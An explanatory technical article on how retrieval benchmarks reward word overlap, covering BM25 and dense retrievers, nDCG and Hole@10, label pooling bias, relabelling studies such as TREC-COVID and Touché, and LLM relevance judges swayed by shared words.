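# Building and judging datasets that test whether retrieval systems see past shared words

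## What retrieval tests measure and where word overlap enters

Information retrieval is the task of finding the documents in a large collection that answer a query. Web search engines, library catalogues, and chatbots that look up passages before they reply all do it. The program that finds the documents, called a retriever, scores them against the query and returns them in order of score. One simple signal it can use is how many of the query's words a document repeats. Word overlap so often points to the right documents that it is hard to tell whether a given retriever uses any better signal.

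A retrieval test has four parts. The corpus is the collection of documents to search, and the queries are the questions or keywords to search it with. Relevance labels record people's judgments of whether a document satisfies a query, and a document with a positive label is a gold document for that query. A metric turns the retriever's ranking and the labels into a number. The design goes back to experiments at the Cranfield library in England between 1958 and 1966. *Evaluating the performance of information retrieval systems using test collections* recounts that Cyril Cleverdon wanted "a laboratory type situation" where he could compare ways of indexing documents without the interfering variables of a working library.

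*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 English datasets from nine kinds of search task into one benchmark, though the labels in many of them favour keyword systems. MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2022), took its retrieval part from BEIR and added other tasks such as classification and clustering. Most later work on retrieval is measured against one or both of these benchmarks.

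Retrieval datasets label only a small fraction of their query-document pairs. MS MARCO, a collection of web passages that many retrievers train on, has about 8.8 million passages and 6,980 test queries in the version Thakur and colleagues used. That makes about 62 billion query-passage pairs, but on average only 1.1 passages per query are labelled relevant. The usual metrics count an unjudged document, one that nobody has labelled for the query, as irrelevant.

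### Scoring by shared words

BM25 is the standard keyword formula, and it dates from the 1990s. It goes through the query term by term, gives the document points for each term it contains, and adds up the points:

$$\text{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(t,D)}{k_1\left(\frac{b\,|D|}{\text{avgdl}}+1-b\right)+f(t,D)}\cdot\text{IDF}(t)$$

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}\right)$$

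Here f(t, D) is the number of times term t occurs in document D, |D| is the document's length in words, and avgdl is the average document length in the corpus. N is the number of documents, and n(t) is the number that contain t. The inverse document frequency (IDF) factor gives rare terms more weight than common ones.

The fraction raises a document's score each time a query word is repeated, but by less each time. With k₁ at 1.5 and a document of average length, one occurrence gives a factor of 1, two give 1.43 and ten give 2.17, and the factor never exceeds 2.5. The fraction also lowers the scores of long documents, which contain more words of every kind. Stanford NLP's textbook page *Okapi BM25* explains that a k₁ of 0 ignores repetition and a very large k₁ uses the raw count, while a b of 1 corrects fully for length and a b of 0 does not correct for it. Typical values are 1.5 for k₁ and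 0.75 for b, according to *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025).

Take the query "fix leaking tap" and a corpus of just two documents:

- A: "A dripping tap usually needs a new washer" (8 words)
- B: "Police fix a date for the hearing on leaking phone tap records" (12 words)

Document A, the plumbing advice, is the useful one; B is about a police hearing. The average length is 10 words. "Tap" occurs in both documents, so its IDF is ln 1.2, or 0.18. "Fix" and "leaking" occur in one document each, so each has an IDF of ln 2, or 0.69. Document A is shorter than average, and its length correction makes the fraction 2.5 / 2.275, or 1.10; for B it is 2.5 / 2.725, or 0.92. A therefore scores 0.18 × 1.10 = 0.20. B matches all three terms and scores (0.18 + 0.69 + 0.69) × 0.92, or 1.44 when calculated from unrounded values, which is about seven times A's score. B also ranks first with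 the settings that Thakur and colleagues used, 0.9 and 0.4, which give A 0.19 and B 1.51.

(The "1 +" inside the logarithm matters in so small a corpus. An older version of the formula omits it, and there a term that occurs in more than half of the documents gets a negative weight, so that containing "tap" would cost a document points.)

The arithmetic treats "dripping" and "leaking" as unrelated terms. Researchers call this problem the lexical gap. A document that uses none of the query's terms scores zero, however well it answers the query. The arithmetic also doesn't distinguish a tap in a kitchen from a tap on a telephone, and word order doesn't affect the score.

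### Scoring by vectors, and by reading

Dense retrievers came in largely to close that gap. An encoder, which is a neural network trained on text, turns the query into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in most of the dense models that Thakur and colleagues tested). The same encoder or a sister network does this for every document. Documents whose vectors lie close to the query's vector come out on top. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *The LaPraDoR*, measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

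$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E_Q(q)\cdot E_D(d)}{\lVert E_Q(q)\rVert\,\lVert E_D(d)\rVert}$$

E_Q encodes the query and E_D encodes the document. Because a document's vector does not depend on the query, the operator can compute all the document vectors in advance, then run a fast nearest-neighbour search when someone types a question.

No position in such a vector stands for a particular word, so two texts can have similar vectors without sharing any words. The paper that made the approach popular, *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), gives the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage that answers it by saying the actor Sala Baker portrayed "the villain Sauron". BM25 can match "lord" and "rings" here, but not "bad guy". In many real cases, too, the topic words match but the words that decide the answer do not.

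Whether a dense retriever learns to connect "bad guy" with "villain" depends on its training. Developers train the model on queries with relevant and irrelevant documents, so that it moves the vectors of relevant documents closer to the query's and those of irrelevant documents further away. For the 2020 model, the irrelevant examples included a passage that BM25 had ranked high, which should discourage the model from relying on repeated words alone. But if the relevant passages in the training data mostly repeat the query's words too, a model can lower its training error a good deal just by learning to match words. Representing text as vectors does not prevent this, and it makes the word matching harder to see.

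A reranker takes the query and a candidate document together as one input, so each word of the query can affect how the model interprets each word of the document. It could in principle use "phone" and "records" to work out which sort of tap document B is about. But it is slower, because it can't process documents before the query arrives. On a corpus of a million documents, Thakur and colleagues measured about 20 milliseconds per query for BM25 on an ordinary processor and 14 to 20 milliseconds for dense retrievers on a graphics chip. Reranking BM25's top 100 documents took 450 milliseconds on the graphics chip and 6.1 seconds on the processor.

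For that reason, rerankers score only a short list of documents from a faster retriever and cannot recover a document missing from that list. If BM25 produces the list and the best answer shares no words with the query, the reranker never scores that answer.

### From a ranking to a number

Most of the scores in this field are nDCG@10, a number from 0 to 1 for how near the top of the first ten results the relevant documents stand. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, built the measure on two observations: highly relevant documents are worth more than marginal ones, and a document further down is worth less because the user is less likely to reach it. In the form now usual, each result contributes its relevance grade divided by a discount that grows with its rank i:

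$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{IDCG@10}}$$

IDCG@10 is the DCG of the best possible ranking, so a perfect ranking has an nDCG@10 of 1. Suppose a query has a single gold document, with grade 1, and the retriever puts it at rank 3. The DCG is 1 / log₂ 4 = 0.5. The best ranking would put the document at rank 1, for a DCG of 1 / log₂ 2 = 1, so the nDCG@10 is 0.5. The score would be 0.63 at rank 2, 0.29 at rank 10 and 0 at rank 11. The 2002 version discounts by log₂ i instead, starting at rank 2, and would give 0.63 for rank 3, so comparing scores requires knowing which formula each piece of software uses.

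Recall@k is a simpler metric: the share of a query's gold documents that the retriever places in its first k results, regardless of their order. The single gold document at rank 3 gives a Recall@1 of 0 and a Recall@10 of 1. If there are two gold documents, at ranks 3 and 40, Recall@10 is 0.5, Recall@100 is 1, and nDCG@10 falls to 0.31 because the best ranking would put both at the top. Recall@100 is the metric to use when a reranker will process the first 100 results. Thakur and colleagues chose nDCG@10 as BEIR's main metric because it accounts for rank and works with both binary and graded labels.

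Both metrics see only ranks and labels. Neither carries any trace of why a document came out where it did.

### When shared words mislead

A convenient measure of word overlap is the overlap coefficient, the fraction of query terms that occur in the document. For the query "fix leaking tap", the documents of a corpus fall into four groups, according to whether they contain none, one, two or all three of the terms.

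| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **High overlap** | "To fix a leaking tap, close the valve and replace the washer" (3 of 3 terms) | "Police fix a date for the hearing on leaking phone tap records" (3 of 3) |
| **Low overlap** | "A dripping tap usually needs a new washer" (1 of 3) | "The museum opens at ten on Sundays" (0 of 3) |

A lexical shortcut is ranking by shared words where relevance depends on meaning. It correctly ranks the repair instructions high and the museum's opening hours low, but it misranks the dripping tap and the police hearing.

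In a corpus of millions, nearly every document is irrelevant to a given query and shares few words with it, so any working retriever will rank it low. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on which documents compete with the gold document near the top. If the gold document repeats the query's words and no irrelevant document does, a retriever can rank it first just by counting shared words. If a distractor (an irrelevant document that resembles a relevant one) has just as much overlap, the count is tied, and something incidental, such as document length, may decide the order. A gold document with low overlap is already at a disadvantage under word counting, and it will rank below a distractor that repeats the query.

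A benchmark might have 100 queries with one gold document each. In 95 of them, the gold document shares the most words with the query. In the other five, it is worded differently, and enough distractors repeat the query's words to fill the first ten places. A program that only counts shared words scores 1 on each of the 95 queries and 0 on the other five, for an average nDCG@10 of 0.95. A retriever that matches by meaning, but ranks the gold document second on 14 of the 100 queries and first on the rest, also averages 0.95. A leaderboard would show a tie between a system that fails on every paraphrase in the test and one that handles them all. Adding another thousand queries in the same proportions would make both averages more precise but would not separate the two systems.

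### Why overlap still counts as evidence

A good retriever should not ignore shared words. People who write about leaking taps tend to use the words "leaking" and "tap", and somebody who searches for a surname or a part number usually wants that exact string, which dense retrievers can miss. BEIR's results strongly support using shared words. On MS MARCO, BM25 scored 0.228 against 0.408 for TAS-B, a dense retriever trained on that collection. But across BEIR's own 18 datasets, TAS-B averaged 2.8% below BM25, and ANCE, another dense retriever trained on MS MARCO, averaged 7.4% below. The reranker applied to BM25's results did best, at 11% above BM25. Those models date from 2021 and the labels helped BM25 somewhat, but *Latent Terms* (2026) still describes BM25 as "surprisingly competitive" with neural methods.

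Xu and colleagues multiplied each document's BM25 score by its cosine similarity to the query. Without any labelled training data, their system beat all the dense retrievers they compared it with on BEIR. But a document that shares no terms with the query has a BM25 score of zero, so its combined score is also zero, however close its vector is to the query's.

Dense retrievers also learn to favour shared words from training on relevance labels, even though they aren't designed to. In *Are We There Yet?*, Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues (2022) ran about 49,000 MS MARCO queries through several models and counted how often the top passage shared no token (a word or piece of a word) with the query. For a language model with no retrieval training, this happened on 46.5% of queries, and every such passage in the sample they judged by hand was irrelevant. For TAS-B, a trained dense retriever,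 it happened on 37 queries.

The researchers also judged the 37 passages with zero overlap and found most of them relevant. The share was 62%, lower than the 72% for passages that had exactly one token in common with the query and the roughly 80% for ordinary queries. We cannot tell from these counts whether TAS-B returned so many word-sharing passages because they were relevant or because they shared words, since relevance and shared words usually occur together in ordinary queries.

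## Checking an existing benchmark for word overlap and missing labels

In some benchmarks, relevance and shared words go together more closely than in real searches, because of the way people wrote the queries or chose the documents to label. Anyone with a copy of the queries, the corpus and the labels can check for this in five steps:

1. Compute the overlap coefficient between each query and its gold documents.
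2. Run BM25 and count how often it ranks a gold document first.
3. For each system in the comparison, count the unjudged documents among its top ten results.
4. Label those documents.
5. Score every system again with the fuller labels.

Steps 1 and 2 measure how well word counting alone scores on the benchmark. The remaining steps show whether missing labels lower some systems' scores.

### Where the extra overlap comes from

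One cause of word overlap is that the query's writer was looking at the document. The annotators of PoQuAD, a Polish reading-comprehension dataset, wrote questions about a Wikipedia passage they were given, and someone who has just read a passage easily reuses its words. Rybak, Przybyła and Ogrodniczuk (2022), in *PolQA*, point out that such questions can also be unclear without the passage, as in "What day did the battle start?" Queries that a language model generates from a passage also reuse its words. In *FormBench* (2026), a benchmark of generated queries about patents, BM25 scores 0.19 on the quarter of queries with the least overlap and 0.51 on the quarter with the most.

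The other cause is the labelling. Nobody can read millions of documents for every query, so the makers of a dataset run a search system, and annotators label only what it returns. If that system matches keywords, annotators never see relevant documents that use different words from the query, and those documents later count as irrelevant. Thakur and colleagues give two examples from BEIR. The candidates for BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, were found by term matching, and seven of the eight techniques used to collect candidate tweets for Signal-1M relied on matching words. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) notes that MTEB inherited many of BEIR's problems along with its datasets.

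The cause is worth identifying because it determines the remedy. New labels can repair a dataset whose candidates came from keyword search, but they don't help when queries copy wording from their gold documents. Those queries need to be rewritten or replaced.

### Measuring the overlap

A benchmark's overlap figure is the overlap coefficient (the fraction of the query's terms that the document contains) averaged over all pairs of a query and a gold document.

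The result depends heavily on what counts as a term. Take the query "how do I fix a leaking tap" and the document "To fix a leaking tap, close the valve and replace the washer". Four of the query's seven words occur in the document, for a coefficient of 0.57. Removing the function words "how", "do", "I" and "a" raises it to 1. In inflected languages, the result also depends on whether words must match exactly or only in their dictionary forms (lemmas). For one set of question-passage pairs in PolQA, a Polish dataset of quiz questions, the overlap is 15.5% with exact matching and 35.6% with lemmas. Overlap figures for two benchmarks are comparable only if the same script produced both.

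In *A Thorough Examination on Zero-shot Dense Retrieval*, Ren, Qu and colleagues (2022) computed the coefficient for six BEIR datasets and compared it with the scores of BM25 and of dense retrievers not trained on those datasets. The scores below are MRR@10 multiplied by 100. MRR@10 is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, with a query counted as 0 if its top ten results contain no relevant document.

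| Dataset | BM25 | Dense, trained on MS MARCO | Dense, trained on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 62.2 | 48.0 | 40.5 |
| BioASQ | 46.0 | 30.9 | 24.1 |
| Quora | 73.8 | 71.4 | 76.8 |
| ArguAna | 20.8 | 21.6 | 9.7 |
| SciDocs | 20.7 | 24.1 | 24.3 |
| FiQA | 29.7 | 35.1 | 23.9 |

BM25 did better overall than the dense retrievers on datasets with a large overlap, such as SciFact and BioASQ, and worse on those with a small one. The exception was Quora, where the dense retrievers did about as well as BM25 despite the overlap. The task there is to find duplicates of a question, so the query and gold document are two similarly worded questions.

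Six datasets can't show whether BM25 does better because of word overlap or because it copes better with unfamiliar subjects. Thakur and colleagues attributed the poor results of dense retrievers on BioASQ to the distance between biomedical text and the web passages the models had trained on. That explanation could also fit SciFact, which consists of scientific claims, but SciDocs is scientific too, and dense retrievers led there. Ren and colleagues also examined the system by Xu and colleagues that multiplies BM25's score by a cosine similarity. Removing BM25 lowered its nDCG@10 from 0.511 to 0.308 on BioASQ and from 0.687 to 0.599 on SciFact, but only from 0.343 to 0.314 on FiQA, where overlap is low. These drops are consistent with either explanation.

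PolQA comes closer to a controlled comparison because it collected passages for the same 7,000 questions in three ways. In the first, annotators searched with any tool they liked, including Google and Wikipedia's own search. In the second, a neural retriever proposed five passages per question, and annotators accepted or rejected them. In the third, which was the quickest, BM25 fetched 100 passages, a reranker picked five, and annotators judged those. The table gives the share of the question's lemmas that occur in the passage.

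| How annotators got the passage | Relevant passages | Irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| Free search | 35.6% | 28.7% |
| Neural retriever | 42.8% | 27.8% |
| BM25 and reranker | 51.5% | 47.9% |

The rise from 35.6% to 51.5% comes from the choice of candidates, since the questions are the same (apart from some for which one method or another found nothing). Even 35.6% is probably too high, because the search engines that the annotators used also match words. Dataset makers accept the bias because it saves time. Finding a passage by free search took 75.5 seconds on average, while judging a proposed one took 13.6 seconds.

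The last column shows that, among the passages BM25 proposed, the irrelevant ones share nearly as many words with the question as the relevant ones do, so counting shared words would hardly tell them apart. Because the average over gold documents does not show this, it helps to compute the coefficient for the highest-ranked irrelevant documents as well.

Rybak and colleagues kept only the free-search passages for their validation and test sets, but they recommend the quick method for training. A retriever trained with the quick method found a relevant passage in its top ten for 62.0% of test questions, compared with 51.5% for one trained on free-search passages. The high word overlap in the quick method's training labels evidently did not harm the retriever much.

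### How often BM25 is already right

Unlike the overlap coefficient, the BM25 top-1 rate accounts for competing documents. It is the share of queries for which BM25 ranks a gold document first. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, used it to check two test sets. BM25 ranked the gold passage first for 36.3% of 951 generated queries about 200 Wikipedia articles, and for 22.7% of 4,303 questions from QASPER, which readers had asked about research papers on language processing. The researchers concluded that neither set could be solved trivially by matching words.

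There is no fixed threshold between a good rate and a bad one. A larger corpus lowers the rate because it contains more competing passages, while extra gold passages raise it. QASPER has more competing passages and more gold passages. The rate is most useful for comparing two sets of queries over the same corpus, or as a warning when it is extreme. In the previous section's invented benchmark of 100 queries, the rate would be 95%, leaving only five queries that could distinguish a word counter from a better system.

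Reporting scores separately for the queries on which BM25 fails makes those five visible. The comparison is fair only among the other systems, because BM25 scores badly on that subset by construction. Some of its apparent failures may also be queries where it ranked a relevant document first, but nobody had labelled that document.

### Counting and filling the holes

In the earliest test collections, people judged every document for every query. When collections grew too large for that, the organisers of TREC (the Text REtrieval Conference), where research teams test their search systems on shared collections, turned to pooling. They merge the top results from every participating system into one pool per query, and assessors judge the documents in it. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) explains that if the systems are good and diverse enough,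 the pool will contain most of the relevant documents, so treating the rest as irrelevant does little harm. The paper also warns that pools must grow with the corpus, but judging budgets seldom grow enough to allow this. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) reports that the 2021 track had so many relevant results that it ran out of judging resources and left many of them unlabelled.

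Pool diversity is the condition most likely to fail. If keyword systems filled the pool, a later dense retriever will return documents that no assessor saw. Hole@10 is the share of a system's top ten results that are unjudged, averaged over the queries. Computing it requires a record of the documents that assessors rejected, because positive labels alone don't distinguish rejected documents from unseen ones.

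Suppose the pool for "fix leaking tap" came from keyword search and contains two gold documents. These are the first four results from two systems. Assessors have judged everything at ranks 5 to 10 irrelevant.

| Rank | Keyword system | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "To fix a leaking tap, close the valve…" (relevant) | "A dripping tap usually needs a new washer" (unjudged) |
| 2 | "Police fix a date for the hearing…" (irrelevant) | "To fix a leaking tap, close the valve…" (relevant) |
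| 3 | "Leaking tap? Fix it with a new washer" (relevant) | "How to choose a kitchen tap" (unjudged) |
| 4 | "Phone tap leaked to the press" (irrelevant) | "Leaking tap? Fix it with a new washer" (relevant) |

Hole@10 is 0% for the keyword system and 20% for the dense retriever. With two gold documents, the best possible DCG is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. The keyword system's DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so its nDCG@10 is 0.92. The dense retriever's DCG is 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06, so its nDCG@10 is 0.65.

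Now an assessor reads the two unjudged documents, marking the one about the dripping tap relevant and the buying guide irrelevant. The best possible DCG rises to 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13. The dense retriever's DCG is now 1 + 0.63 + 0.43 = 2.06, so its score is 0.97. The keyword system's ranking has not changed, but its score falls to 0.70 because it missed a document that is now labelled relevant. One new relevant label has reversed the order of the two systems, so every system needs a new score after relabelling, including those without holes.

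Thakur and colleagues did this for TREC-COVID in 2021. The collection has 50 queries about the pandemic and 171,332 scientific papers. Its pool came from many teams' systems, which should make it one of the fairer datasets in BEIR. The researchers labelled 980 query-document pairs themselves, following the original guidelines and without knowing which system had returned which document.

| System | Hole@10 | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
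|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| BM25 with reranker | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| ANCE (dense) | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| TAS-B (dense) | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| DPR (dense) | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 |

ANCE went from a tie with BM25 to a clear lead. The keyword system's score dropped in the example, but BM25's didn't, presumably because TREC-COVID had almost 500 relevant documents per query before anyone added more, enough to fill the ideal top ten.

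TAS-B had more unjudged results in its top ten than any other system, and it still scored 0.113 below BM25 after those results were judged. So a high Hole@10 means that a score is uncertain, but it doesn't show how much too low the score is, if at all. Another problem was that TAS-B's top-ten results on this collection had a median length of 10 words, against 160 for ANCE.

### How far partial labels can mislead

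Measuring how missing labels affect a ranking of systems requires a dataset with nearly all the labels. Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024) built one from Wikipedia in *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*. Each query describes a group, such as "journals about linguistics", and a passage is relevant if it shows that something belongs to the group. The team took the group members from Wikipedia's "list of" pages, used Wikipedia's links to find passages that mention them, and had GPT-4 judge about 250,000 of these passages. The dataset has 1,196 queries, with an average of 50 relevant passages each.

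The researchers ranked 12 retrieval systems by Recall@20 using all the labels. Then they kept a single gold passage per query, as in many popular datasets, and ranked the systems again. They measured error as the share of system pairs that came out in the wrong order, which would be 50% if the order were random. When they chose the passage at random, the error was 3.2%. When they kept the relevant passage that one of the retrieval systems ranked highest, the error averaged 19.2%. Keeping the longest relevant passage gave an error of 22.8%, and keeping the shortest gave 15.1%.

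For example, the keyword method QLD ranked best among the remaining systems when BM25 had picked the labels, but worst when the dense retriever DPR had picked them.

So the way passages are chosen for labeling does more damage than the shortage of labels. But random selection is impractical, because an assessor would have to read far too many irrelevant passages to find a relevant one by chance. Rassin and colleagues estimate that it would take roughly 16,000 judgments per query for a corpus like MS MARCO. MS MARCO's candidates were the top ten passages from Bing, so its labels are system-picked.

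The number of labels needed depends on how close the systems are in performance. For pairs with a highly significant difference (p below 0.01), labeling about 20% of the relevant passages brought the error down to around 10%. For pairs without a significant difference, nearly all the relevant passages had to be labeled. Pooling may find far fewer than that. For 23 queries, pooling the top 20 results of all 12 systems found 346 relevant passages. The study's own method had already found 990 for the same queries, including all but 35 of those in the pool.

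These figures have two limitations. First, queries that ask for every member of a group have many more relevant passages than ordinary questions do, so a pool of fixed depth misses more of them. Second, GPT-4 assigned the labels. Human raters agreed with 84.7% of a sample, but they could see GPT-4's label while deciding, and most of their disagreements were over passages it had marked relevant.

### When missing labels are not the explanation

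Touché 2020 looks like a clear case of biased labels. It is the BEIR dataset for finding arguments on debated questions such as "Should bottled water be banned?", with 49 queries and 382,545 documents from debating websites. BM25 scores 0.367, while the best dense retriever in a list of 12 scores 0.272. Most of the teams whose results went into the pool had used keyword methods, and only their top five results were included. Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models*, found a Hole@10 of 61.6% for BM25 and 77.8% for TAS-B.

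They first removed all document titles and every document shorter than 20 words. These short documents made up about a fifth of the corpus, and most contained no argument. Then they hired annotators with debating experience, who added the 1,064 relevance judgments still missing for six systems. This took 10 to 15 hours at $14.86 an hour, so relabelling on this scale is affordable. More than three quarters of the newly judged documents were relevant.

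| System | Original nDCG@10 | Without short documents and titles | With new labels too |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| DRAGON+ (dense) | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| TAS-B (dense) | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

The new labels raised every system's score greatly, and the dense retrievers gained most. DRAGON+'s gap to BM25 fell from 0.127 to 0.067. BM25 still led even with every document in every top ten judged, so missing labels explained only part of its advantage.

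For the query "Should social security be privatized?", the dense retriever DRAGON+ ranked first a document titled "Social Security R.I.B Should be Privatized" whose complete text was "Pass". Before the clean-up, just over half of the top-ten results from TAS-B, another dense retriever, were irrelevant or unjudged documents of fewer than 20 words, compared with 0.8% of BM25's. (TREC-COVID has a similar surplus of very short documents, because many of its papers lack an abstract.) Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues suspect that a short text that repeats the query gets a vector close to the query's. If so, the dense retrievers scored below BM25 here partly because shared words misled them more than they misled BM25.

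BM25's formula gives some protection against this. If a document is joined to a copy of itself, its term counts and length both double. The fraction in the formula then rises slightly or stays the same, so the longer version never scores lower. In a test on artificially repeated documents, the longer version scored no lower in 99.6% of cases with BM25, but in only 35.2% with TAS-B.

The short documents can't fully explain BM25's lead, since it persisted after the team deleted them. The annotators agreed only moderately about what makes an argument relevant (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the study tested no rerankers. But the case shows why the relabelling step is necessary, because someone who looked only at the overlap and the Hole@10 would have predicted that BM25's lead was an artefact.

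### Labelling the pool with language models

Gaps in the labels reappear whenever a new kind of retriever arrives. The standard way to test whether a pool of judged documents will hold up is to leave out one contributor's documents and see whether the ranking of systems changes. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), which covers searching across languages, reports that the ranking was slightly unstable when each team was left out in turn, and attributes this to there being only four teams.

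*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, September 2026) applied the test to labels from a language model. The method pools the top 100 results of every system, and GPT-4.1 grades each query-document pair once, from 0 to 2. When a new system joins, GPT-4.1 grades only the documents that no earlier system returned. Comparing 62 set-ups for searching financial news took 766,350 judgments and about $800, roughly a fifth of what separate evaluations would have required.

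They ran the leave-one-out test on 11 systems from six families: BM25, and one family for each of five embedding models, the encoders behind dense retrievers. For each family in turn, they removed the documents that only that family had contributed, counted them as irrelevant, and recorded how many pairs of systems swapped order in the ranking across the six removals.

| Dataset | Pairs that changed places | Largest loss in nDCG@10 |
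|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 0.008 |

Pooling bias is thus still a problem with current embedding models, though its size varies a great deal between datasets. Judging the missing documents undid all 19 swaps, but this was guaranteed because the reference ranking was based on GPT-4.1's complete labels. It therefore doesn't show that those labels are right. Ranking systems by nDCG@10 with GPT-4.1's labels agreed with the human ranking on 91% of system pairs for Natural Questions but only 78% for TREC-COVID, where specialists made the human labels. Most of the disagreements involved systems too close for the human labels to separate reliably.

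If the judge used to fill in a benchmark's missing labels is itself swayed by shared words, the new labels will bring back the old bias. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by adding one sentence to passages that both people and the models had judged irrelevant. When the sentence was the query itself, Gemma graded most of the passages "perfectly relevant", while Mistral and Qwen mostly did not raise their grades. Even a sentence that only listed the query's words raised some grades. In another version, the added sentence answered the query without using any of its words. For "do goldfish grow", the sentence was about how "these orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size. Most of the models then gave a middling grade and rarely the top one. That may be partly fair, since the rest of the passage was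 still off the subject.

Even a large model may mistake shared words for relevance. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) tested models up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found that many of them label clearly irrelevant passages as relevant when the passages contain the query's words. A model can do this and still agree well with human judges on average, so an agreement score won't reveal the problem.

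Studies disagree on whether LLM judges' errors favour keyword systems. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) had five models complete a TREC pool and found them more lenient than people, but about equally so for all systems. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that such judges may favour traditional retrieval over neural methods. The figures of Nelson and colleagues could support either view. They describe GPT-4.1's inflation of scores as roughly uniform, but BM25 gained the most on two of their four datasets, with increases of 74% on FiQA (average 51%) and 46% on Natural Questions (average 17%). A judge that overrates documents sharing words with the query would produce that pattern, but so would sparse human labels that missed good documents BM25 found. A system that starts from a low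 score also gains more in percentage terms from the same absolute increase.

People can find out whether the model's labels favour keyword matching on a particular benchmark by labelling a sample of the new documents themselves, without seeing which system returned each one or what grade the model gave it. The labels will favour keyword matching if the model wrongly accepts more of BM25's documents than of the dense retrievers', or if it rejects relevant documents mainly when they share few words with the query. Adding the query to passages already known to be irrelevant, and checking whether the model then accepts them, is an easier first test because it needs no new human labels.

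## Sampling real web searches and weighting hard queries

A benchmark with complete and unbiased labels can still rank the wrong retriever first if its documents and queries differ from those found in actual use. Web search involves a very large corpus, many copied and machine-written pages, and queries from both people and AI agents. Changing only the share of low-overlap queries, which have few words in common with their gold documents, can change which of two systems scores higher.

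### Corpus size and copied pages

A larger corpus contains more distractors, so the same retriever can rank the gold document lower. Suppose that, for some query, one irrelevant document in every million scores higher than the gold document. A corpus of 100,000 documents will usually contain no such document, so the gold document ranks first. A corpus of 190 million will contain about 190 of them, which pushes the gold document out of the top 100.

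Testers can make a small corpus harder by choosing its distractors. BrowseComp-Plus, a test for AI agents that answer difficult research questions by searching, does this with a corpus of about 100,000 documents. The corpus contains the evidence for the test's questions and "hard negatives", irrelevant documents picked because they resemble the evidence. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix* that both the evidence and the distractors therefore depend on the questions. People rarely write web pages with a test question in mind. The team kept the questions but relocated their evidence to ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents.

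The web also holds many copies of the same text, such as reposts and syndicated articles. If only one copy is labelled relevant, the others count as irrelevant. A retriever that ranks two unlabelled copies first and second and the labelled one third gets an nDCG@10 of 0.5, although the user finds the answer in the first result. Deleting the copies corrects the score but makes the corpus less like the web. Labelling every copy keeps the corpus realistic but lets a retriever get a perfect score by showing the same text several times.

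### Machine-written pages

Language models can reword existing pages in bulk, producing near-copies with the same content. *Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how retrievers rank such pages. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rewrote every document in 15 datasets from MS MARCO, TREC and BEIR without seeing the queries. Each rewrite kept the labels of its original, and the corpus included both versions. Because a language model might have been trained on those datasets, *Cocktail* added a sixteenth, with 80 queries about events between November 2023 and January 2024.

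They measured a retriever's preference by computing nDCG@1 separately for the human and the machine versions:

$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{\text{nDCG}_{\text{human}}-\text{nDCG}_{\text{LLM}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{nDCG}_{\text{human}}+\text{nDCG}_{\text{LLM}}\right)}\times 100\%$$

A retriever that scores 0.20 on human pages and 0.30 on machine pages has a relative Δ of −0.10 / 0.25, or −40%. The 12 neural models averaged between roughly −20% and −40%, so all of them tended to rank the machine version higher. More accurate models tended to show a stronger preference, with a correlation of −0.772 between accuracy and relative Δ. Dai and colleagues suspect that the models rely on some shortcut other than meaning. Llama 2 and the retrievers date from 2023 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller with current models.

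This preference complicates any test that uses machine-written text to study word overlap. If a reworded document outranks the original, the retriever may have matched its meaning despite the new words, or it may rank text higher when it is written in a language model's style. A tester who has a model reword the relevant documents should therefore have it reword the distractors too.

### Searches by people and by agents

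People's web searches are often short and ambiguous, and many are not phrased as questions. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *MS MARCO Web Search*, give examples such as "40 inch tv price in india" and "++i and i++ difference". Their dataset combines ClueWeb22, a crawl of about 10 billion pages in 207 languages, with queries and clicks from a year of Bing logs, and is separate from the older MS MARCO passages. The training queries come from the first nine months and the test queries from the last three, because a search engine has to answer future searches with a model trained on past ones.

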